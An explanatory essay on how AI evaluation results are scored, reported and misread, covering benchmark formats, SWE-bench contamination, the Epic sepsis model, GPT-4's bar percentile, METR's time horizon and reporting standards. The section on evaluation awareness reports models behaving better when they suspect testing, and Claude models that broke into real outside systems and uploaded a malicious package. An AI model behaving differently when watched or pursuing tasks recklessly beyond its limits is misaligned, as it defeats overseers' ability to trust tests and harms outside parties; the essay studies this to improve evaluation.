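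Guessing would score 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options and close to zero on open questions. The scoring rule determines whether a partly correct answer earns credit. On OSWorld 2.0, partial credit nearly doubled Opus 5's score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of their scoring. About a fifth required an output format that can itself be hard for models.

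When a person or another model grades the answers, readers need to know who or what graded them and how the grades were checked. Language models graded at least part of 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review, and people graded part of 13.0%. For its long-form questions on biological risk, OpenAI used its o1-preview model as the grader, compared the grades with a biosecurity expert's, and revised the rubric. Readers would have learned more from the rate of agreement than from the fact that a check took place. Under STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, evaluators should report that comparison and include an example item, which shows a test's difficulty better than a description does.

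### The virology test in the o3 report

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used 350 of the test's questions, none of them public, to assess biological risk in the o3 report. It stated that the questions were multiple choice with a single answer, and reported that all its models scored above a human average of 40%.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares these results with later ones from SecureBio, as part of a wider comparison of model reports. In the format SecureBio recommends, a model must select every correct answer and no others.

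| Format | Tester | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the one correct answer | OpenAI | 59% | 59% |
| Choose all the correct answers | SecureBio | 35% | 44% |

A risk assessor who saw only the first row would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of laboratory work, and would have had no reason to strengthen the safeguards if o1's were adequate. From the second row, the same assessor would have concluded that the ability had grown by about a quarter in one model generation and still had plenty of room to grow, which is a reason to prepare stronger safeguards before the next model arrives.

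Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its saturation point, where better models stop scoring higher. The all-or-nothing rule also magnifies differences. Suppose each question contains five statements to judge and a model's errors are independent. A model that judges 81% of statements correctly gets all five right 35% of the time (0.81⁵), and one that judges 85% correctly gets all five right 44% of the time (0.85⁵). A 4-point gain per statement would be enough to produce the 9-point gap, though neither format gives the "true" size of the improvement.

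The rows also conflict less than they seem to. With 350 questions, two scores of 59% are compatible with a real difference of about 7 points in either direction. If SecureBio's set was of similar size, its 9-point gap also has a margin of error of about 7 points, so both rows are consistent with a modest real gain. Format may not explain the whole contrast, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

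SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have compared its result with that format. But it could have warned that the single-answer format might hide progress. OpenAI gave a similar warning for another test in the same report, ProtocolQA, explaining that turning 108 multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones made the test harder and more realistic. The choice of format on the virology test probably didn't change the decision to release o3. OpenAI used several biological tests, judged that o3 fell short of its "High" risk threshold, and wrote that it expected models to cross that threshold soon.

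Scores from the two formats are still easy to confuse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a newer model, Beam, a score of 52% on the virology test. That score counts exact matches on the text-only subset, where human experts scored 21.1%. It is more comparable to o3's 44% than to o3's 59%, although the 44% came from a different selection of questions. Comparing it with the 59% can make Beam look worse than o3. The Beam report states both the subset and the scoring rule, so a careful reader can tell which comparison is closer.

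### SWE-bench Verified, from August 2024 to February 2026

Naming the items doesn't help if they are faulty or the model has already seen them. Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard coding benchmark in announcements of new models. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report or request and the project's code, and hidden tests then check the changes it makes. Some of the tests fail without the requested change, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

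OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because many tasks in its predecessor, SWE-bench, were unfair. The company had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each, and rejected a task if any of the three found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest. It warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

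The screening initially appeared to have worked. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined 40 of the tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve and judged 14 invalid. They estimated the error rate for the whole benchmark at 5–10%. They were more concerned about its narrow range, since about 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour and nearly half come from a single project, Django. Tasks from the same project are related, so the benchmark measures general coding ability less precisely than 500 independent tasks would.

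OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
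| Tests check for extra features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function by a name that isn't in the description, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for a strong model, and faulty tasks are more common among those. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, but it is already well above Brand and Denain's estimate.

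The other finding was contamination, meaning that test items or their solutions were in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one mentioned an option that the tests required but the task did not, and placed it in roughly the right version of Django. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task to see what they remembered. All three reproduced the original human repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that better scores "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark" in training.

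The probing shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. Earlier evidence had the same limit. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) reports that models such as o3 could name the file that needed repair with up to 76% accuracy without seeing the code. Memory of the tasks would explain this accuracy, but general knowledge of how Django organises its files would also explain part of it.

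Later scores strengthen the case. Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard in September 2026 with 97%. The firm has since archived the leaderboard because the benchmark is saturated. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. OpenAI described these tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some of the passes may reflect skill or a lucky guess at the missing requirement, but memory very likely played a part.

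OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and CAIS moved its public dashboard to it. The best models' score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of those tasks, in which an AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and a review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. This time the faults included tests so lax that they let incomplete repairs pass. Because unfair tests lower scores and lax tests raise them, the overall direction of the error is unclear.

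Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates the second audit to July 2026 and points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit. Without those verdicts, outsiders can't recalculate old scores on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes the results of manual reviews, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked items, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Publishing the verdicts would do harm if developers then tuned their models to the cleaner tasks, but these tasks are already public.

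### When the items don't match the name

A benchmark can have sound items, a reliable grader and full documentation and still not measure the ability it is named for. Whether it does is a question of construct validity, which is hard to settle because nobody can observe an ability such as reasoning directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two of the usual checks. Scores from different tests of mathematical reasoning should agree to some degree (convergent validity), and a test should be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

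Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles that introduced the benchmarks offered evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare models in 16.0%. Some relied on convenience samples (items that were easy to obtain), 27.0% partly and 12.3% entirely. The review covers papers from leading conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out most benchmarks that companies built for themselves.

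Choosing questions for convenience can bias a test in ways that a full list of the questions wouldn't reveal. The AIME competition doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score on AIME therefore doesn't predict how well a model calculates with awkward numbers. In their review, Bean and colleagues are more positive about GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They consider it generally valid for school mathematics, but say that more support would be needed to treat it as a test of "logical reasoning", which its makers also mention.

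A model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified may resolve fewer than 60% of real software issues, because the score counts repairs that pass automated tests, and project maintainers would reject many of those. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for that strictness, METR found that about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests would not have been accepted. The pass rate under the maintainers was about 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate under the automated tests.

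Some rejected repairs were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or didn't fix the bug. METR doesn't treat the rejections as evidence of a limit on what the models can do, since a human developer would get comments and try again, and better prompting might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap between passing the tests and being accepted may have changed. The automated score accurately measured how many repairs passed the tests, but it didn't measure how many the projects would accept.

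## Which people and settings the score is taken to represent

A score can be accurate for the people and setting tested but badly wrong for the ones a reader has in mind. A language model may answer multiple-choice medical questions well but write poor consultation notes. Singapore AISI therefore advises evaluators of a medical documentation system to test it on clinician–patient summaries. The best-documented failure of this kind involves a much simpler form of AI, a statistical formula that hundreds of US hospitals installed to warn staff about sepsis.

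### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. Prompt antibiotics save lives, but doctors often can't tell at the time whether a patient has sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that reads a patient's record several times an hour and gives a risk score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

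Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients:

$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{sepsis}}>s_{\text{no sepsis}})$$

The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counted as half. A model that guesses at random gets 0.5. An AUC of 0.8 doesn't mean the model is right about 80% of patients or that 80% of its alerts are correct.

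In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of the model, using 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's own hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare reported that the model issued alerts on 18% of patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case. The model also caught few cases that doctors had overlooked. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all the sepsis cases.

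Epic had built the model with data from three other healthcare organisations and had defined the outcome differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. On this account, Epic's figure measured how well the model anticipated sepsis that staff had recognised and billed for, so a hospital that wanted warning of unrecognised sepsis needed a different figure.

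Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning needed before use and had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag as many potential cases as possible. It added that customers could see the full formula and the accuracy measurements. The point about tuning is fair. The threshold matters less, because the AUC doesn't depend on it and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more than the 67% of cases already missed. The hospital's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

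### Predictions made before the doctors act

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test, fluids or antibiotics. These orders go into the patient's record, which the model uses as input, so the model's score may rise because the doctor is already worried. An alert triggered this way can be correct without giving the doctor any new information.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from late predictions of this kind. They took 77,582 stays at the same Michigan centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and scored the model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off:

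| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row is slightly worse than guessing. It is also the closest to what a hospital would want from an early warning, since staff had ordered a test or treatment before the criteria were met in 84.8% of the sepsis cases. The disappointing 2021 result of 0.63 corresponds to the middle row, so even there the model got credit for some cases that doctors had already spotted.

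The drop to 0.47 may overstate the problem somewhat. An earlier cut-off leaves the model less information about each patient, and an order for a lactate test doesn't prove that a doctor suspected sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics or fluids and ignored the diagnostic tests, the AUC was 0.55, which is still close to guessing.

Becker's Hospital Review reported that the model "correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time" over a whole hospital stay, but the 87% was the model's AUC. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 79% of the sepsis cases, and about five out of six patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

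Epic replied to the 2024 study that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published good results, including 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Those results measure what happened after a hospital introduced the alerts together with a routine for responding to them. They can be true even if the model ranks patients poorly, because a routine that makes nurses recheck sick patients may help whatever prompts it. They don't refute the accuracy figure, but a hospital deciding whether to keep the system should probably give more weight to deaths than to an AUC.

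### Other hospitals and other years

Epic's sepsis model also underperformed outside Michigan. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review by Northwell Health researchers that combined outside tests of Epic's prediction tools. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported, and results varied widely between sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model performed worse where sepsis, other illnesses and cancer were more common, so relying on an average was riskiest for the hospitals with the sickest patients.

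The patients in a single hospital can also change. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, hospitals cancelled routine operations and the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily sepsis alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43%, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Part of the rise was justified because the remaining patients were sicker. Nurses at Michigan Medicine found the number of alerts unmanageable, and the hospital paused them.

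That pause is documented, but the alert load caused it, and nobody seems to have documented a hospital adopting the model because of the 0.76 to 0.83. Epic had 170 customers using the model in 2021, and they had other reasons to adopt it. It cost nothing extra, and *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a STAT News investigation which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms. Epic replied that its incentive programme required a sepsis model, but not specifically its own. Many hospitals had no local figure to compare with Epic's. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, described by the University of Minnesota, 61% evaluated their predictive models for accuracy.

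### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and even the lowest value was close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The original model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. The most important improvement is in timing. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, the new model's AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

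These results are much better, but a hospital would need to check the conditions under which they hold. All four systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so the study didn't test the untuned version. It also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using early scores without one. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so the model would flag 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients were counted as missed, the model would have flagged about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

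The threshold needed to reach 60% was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

Even the unit of counting can change the result. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned second version on 31,951 stays in the Boston area and analysed the same data in two ways:

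| Unit of analysis | AUC | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| One result per hospital stay | 0.86 | 6 |
| Repeated predictions during the stay | 0.62 | 24 |

The first method takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who never had it. This leaves out false alarms from earlier in the stays of patients who developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, which left less time for a false alarm. The second method checks, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. It is closer to the experience of a nurse who responds to each alert, though its results depend on the length of the window. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, with a 12-hour window, and got 0.75 to 0.85 at their four sites. Local tuning may explain part of the difference from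 0.62, but the hospitals and methods also differed.

Epic now cites the four-system study in its defence and correctly says that the Northwell review mostly covers first-generation models. But by Epic's own count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one. Anyone looking up the accuracy of "the Epic Sepsis Model" therefore needs to know which version a result covers.

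### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When a developer compares a model with people, readers have to guess who those people were unless the developer says. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing test for lawyers in many US states. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's score as 298 out of 400 and places it in "the top 10% of test takers". GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, near the bottom 10%.

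The bar exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, so anyone who wants one has to estimate it from other data. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the likely source of GPT-4's percentile to a chart of results from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The February candidates scored much lower than July candidates, so GPT-4's score of 298 ranked higher among them.

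Martínez then kept GPT-4's score fixed and changed the comparison group. For July candidates there was another Illinois chart. For first-time candidates, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal curve, estimated its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from official data, and read off the share of people below GPT-4. For those who passed, the calculation leaves out everyone below the pass mark $c$. A score of $x$ then beats a share of

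$$\frac{\Phi\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{1-\Phi\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The exam is half multiple choice and half written work, and Martínez calculated each half separately:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
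| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 did better than most candidates on multiple choice but worse than most successful candidates on writing. A single percentile for the whole exam doesn't show this, and lawyers' work is much more like the written part. Martínez's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the whole exam among those who passed, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

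Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, who ran the simulated exam with two colleagues from the legal AI company Casetext, defended the 90th-percentile figure. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reports their argument that it was conservative, because they had discarded high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which they thought had harmed students' learning. But the pandemic can't explain the gap between the 90th and the 68th percentile, because the July chart also predates it. Their draft focused on the score of 298 and mentioned the percentile only in a footnote. OpenAI included the percentile in its headline claims and gave no source for it.

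GPT-4's reported score was near the 90th percentile of one group of candidates, so the evidence doesn't point to an arithmetic mistake. Martínez also questioned the score itself. He reproduced the multiple-choice result of 158 out of 200 but doubted how the researchers had graded the written part, where GPT-4 got 140. If the real exam's graders would have been harsher, every figure in the table except those for multiple choice is too high.

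News outlets and legal scholars widely repeated the 90th-percentile figure. Martínez worried that lawyers and their clients would trust GPT-4 with work it couldn't do, but he cited no case of this happening. No documented decision by a law firm, court or client depended on the figure.

### METR's time horizon

People play another part in METR's time horizon, which has become one of the most quoted numbers about AI progress. Here they set the difficulty of the tasks. METR has skilled people do a task, or estimates how long they would need, and then looks at how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve is

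$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs and $\beta$ sets how steeply success declines. The time horizon is $h$, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

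The 27 hours means that a leading model has roughly an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person more than three working days, provided the task resembles METR's. It doesn't mean that the model worked for 27 hours, since models usually work much faster than people, or that someone can hand over three days of work and expect to get it back finished. In METR's 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at a 50% success rate but only about 15 minutes at 80%, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1. If the curve had the same slope today, 27 hours at 50% would become about 7 hours at 80% and 3 hours at 90%. The slope may well have changed, so these figures illustrate how much the chosen success rate matters and are not estimates for any current model.

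The kind of task matters as much. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers can be checked. METR reports that models are also improving at work that is hard to score, but the 27-hour figure doesn't measure that work, and it applies even less to nursing or negotiation.

How long a task takes also depends on which skilled person does it. Someone who has maintained a program for years can fix it far faster than an equally able newcomer. When METR compared the two on its own code in 2025, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. A task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might therefore take a maintainer an afternoon. METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. That is strong evidence about those people on those tasks, but a company would need its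 own comparison to know how a model measures up to its most experienced staff.

Forecasters rely on the time horizon. For example, the AI Futures Project used the earlier trend as one input to *AI 2027*, its widely read 2025 scenario. Nobody seems to have documented a business or policy decision that went wrong because someone misread the time horizon.

### When the model can tell that it is being tested

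A model may behave differently in a test than in real use if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This hardly matters for a bar exam, but it matters for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will deceive its user or sabotage a task. Cues include an implausibly convenient temptation, a company with a generic name, or a file system containing only the evidence needed for the scenario.

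Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, tested whether models could pick up such cues by asking them to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, well above chance but below the human comparison group's 0.92. Models also sometimes raise the possibility without being asked. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. That figure is probably a minimum, because a model can register a cue without mentioning it. Both results come from models that are now more than a year old, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of its present size.

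A small calculation shows what this does to a safety result. Suppose a model recognises a share $q$ of test scenarios, misbehaves at a rate $b_1$ when it thinks it is being tested, and at a rate $b_0$ when it doesn't. The test measures

$$B_{\text{test}}=q\,b_1+(1-q)\,b_0$$

If the model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 2% of the rest, the testers will record a rate of 0.2%. In real use, where it seldom suspects a test, the rate would be close to 2%. If $b_1$ and $b_0$ are equal, awareness does not distort the measured rate, so a high $q$ is no reason to dismiss the result.

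It is hard to tell whether a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Researchers can compare the transcripts in which the model mentions a test with the rest, but the scenarios that look most artificial may also be the ones most likely to elicit misbehaviour, which would confound the comparison. Anthropic used a more direct method on Sonnet 4.5, suppressing patterns in the model's internal activity that were associated with recognising a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent, so part of that model's good behaviour seems to have depended on the setting. Anthropic used the audit in its safety assessment before release, but nobody has shown that a more realistic test would have changed the decision.

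When a model may have recognised a safety test, a clean result supports only the claim that the model behaves well when it has reason to think someone is checking. Readers usually take it to support a broader claim. The result still has some value, since a model that misbehaves even then is plainly unsafe. A bad result is easier to interpret, although a model might also do something in an obvious fiction that it wouldn't do to real people.

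The opposite mistake, treating a real setting as a simulation, caused damage in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September, describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real outside systems, and one of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it still judged the misinformed models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

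Here both the models and the testers relied on a false description of the setting, and outsiders bore the consequences. A report that listed the setting as "simulated" would have repeated the error. Testers of such systems should record what they told the model about its surroundings separately from what they checked about the network it could reach.

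## Datasheets, model cards and evaluation cards

An electronic component usually comes with a datasheet, in which the manufacturer lists the part's performance figures and the conditions under which they hold. The datasheet for a voltage regulator might specify an output of 5 volts, accurate to 2%, at 25 °C with a certain input voltage and load. Many datasheets have a column for test conditions next to the figures. An engineer who plans to run the part at 80 °C can see that the 2% accuracy figure may not apply.

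In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea of a datasheet from the electronics industry. *Datasheets for Datasets* lists questions for people who release machine learning data about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it and who will maintain it. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model and cover its intended uses, its training and evaluation data, the metrics and the results for different groups of people. One of the original examples, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gives separate error rates by age and gender.

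Neither a datasheet nor a model card fully records a test run. A datasheet describes a set of questions, which thousands of testers may use in different ways. A model card has room for scores, but *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross et al., 2025) points out that it has no structured place for how testers obtained them. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) adds that the original model card guidance doesn't require developers to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric. These gaps mattered less in 2019. A smile detector, for example, takes a photograph and returns a label, so a test of it has no scaffold, token limit or reasoning setting to report.

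Medicine has a longer tradition of reporting checklists. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, covers studies of clinical prediction models, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials of AI. TRIPOD+AI requires researchers to define the outcome they predict and explain how and when they assessed it. If a report on the Epic Sepsis Model had met this requirement, hospitals would have learned from it that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes. But according to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), none of the medical checklists fits the most common kind of academic AI test, in which researchers try an existing language model on a task without building a prediction model or running a trial.

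### Six formats since April 2025

The newer formats differ in what a single form describes. The form in *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit, including the people who carried it out. It has fields for the auditors' expertise, who chose and paid them, how much access, time and computing power they had, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. It also has a field for obsolescence criteria, which are changes, such as further fine-tuning, that would make the results out of date. This field is useful for any model that its developer keeps updating under the same name.

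EvalCards summarises one model's results on many benchmarks, while Eval Factsheets describes one benchmark or other test method, regardless of the model tested. Each omits information that the other would include. The factsheet for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, states that prompt format can change scores by 10%, but it can't show which format a particular company used. An EvalCard links each score to a metric and a prompting method, but it has no column for the scaffold or the inference budget. Dhar and colleagues suggest adding computing cost later.

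VERSIO-AI is a 13-item checklist for academic studies of language models. The items include the exact model version, the dates of testing, the tools, the prompts, the number of runs and whether the conclusions fit the evidence. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three items, which they call the Core 3. These are the model version, whether reasoning was on, and the "capability frame", meaning whether the paper makes a claim about the best AI available or about a cheaper model. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences. But under the checklist's separate specification and its template for journals, the grounds for rejection are a missing model version or a missing test date. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two rules. Until they do, a journal that uses the template could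 reject a paper that reports the Core 3 but omits the test date.

The other two are STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests, and Evaluation Cards, which collects published results of all kinds. Evaluation Cards is a separate project from EvalCards, despite the similar names.

| Format | What one form describes | Contents | Who fills it in | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards (April 2025) | An audit and its auditors | 3 principles and 6 kinds of information | Auditors, or developers within a model report | Its creators graded 20 existing reports |
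| STREAM (August 2025) | A chemical or biological benchmark test in a model report | 28 criteria in 6 categories | Developers, with outside testers | Researchers graded published model reports |
| EvalCards (November 2025) | One model's results | Input and output types, languages, capability and safety results, outside risk assessments | Developers | Its creators filled in 3 cards |
| Eval Factsheets (December 2025) | A benchmark or other test method | 27 questions in 5 sections | The test's creators | Its creators filled in 3 factsheets |
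| VERSIO-AI (2026) | A published study of a language model | 13 items | The study's authors | Open for comment, with 6 papers listed as good examples |
| Evaluation Cards (June 2026) | A reported result, with its benchmark and model | 28 fields | Mostly software | Public website |

The last column shows that the forms' intended users have made little use of them. Researchers have used the first five formats mainly to grade other people's documents or to write examples. This is normal for new proposals, but it is still unclear whether a developer facing a launch date would fill one in.

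### How STREAM works

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. They revised it after comments from 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. For each of the 28 criteria, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirements and a full point if it also gives the further details listed. A report that omits any part of the minimum gets nothing for that criterion, whatever else it includes.

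| Category | Example of a minimum | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | Whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability | Which scores would count, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | How many items the model answered | If these were only part of the test, the full number and how the testers chose among them |
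| Model elicitation (3) | The prompting, sampling method, tools and scaffold | The limits on tokens or time, the temperature and the details of the prompts |
| Model performance (3) | A measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval | The number of runs |
| Baseline performance (5) | How much time and which resources the human participants had | How the testers motivated them and how long they actually took |
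| Results interpretation (5) | Some indication of how long the safety team had to consider the results before release | An estimate in days or dates |

Not all 28 criteria apply to every test. Three of the nine grading criteria are for human graders and three are for grading by a model, so a multiple-choice test needs neither set. Three baseline criteria are for tests that have a human comparison, and two are for tests that don't. A multiple-choice test with a human comparison therefore has 20 criteria to meet.

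The first category connects the test to a danger. The developer describes who might misuse the model and how, explains what the score could prove, and prints a sample question with any hazardous parts blacked out. The second category covers the questions and the grading. To get full credit, a developer who changes the scoring that a test's designer recommends must disclose and justify the change. This requirement would now apply to anyone who ran SecureBio's virology test in the single-answer format that OpenAI used for o3.

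Under elicitation, the developer states which version of the model was tested and whether the public received the same one. The developer also states which safeguards were on and whether the testers tried to get around them. If the tested version differed from the released one, full credit requires an estimate of the difference in ability.

The performance category is for reporting average or maximum scores, their uncertainty and any results under other conditions. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an invented model that scores 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with better scaffolding, and 63.7% with better scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five answers. This is more informative than a single score, but the final step introduces the larger budget and the best-of-five rule together, so readers couldn't tell how much each contributed to the last, roughly 11-point gain.

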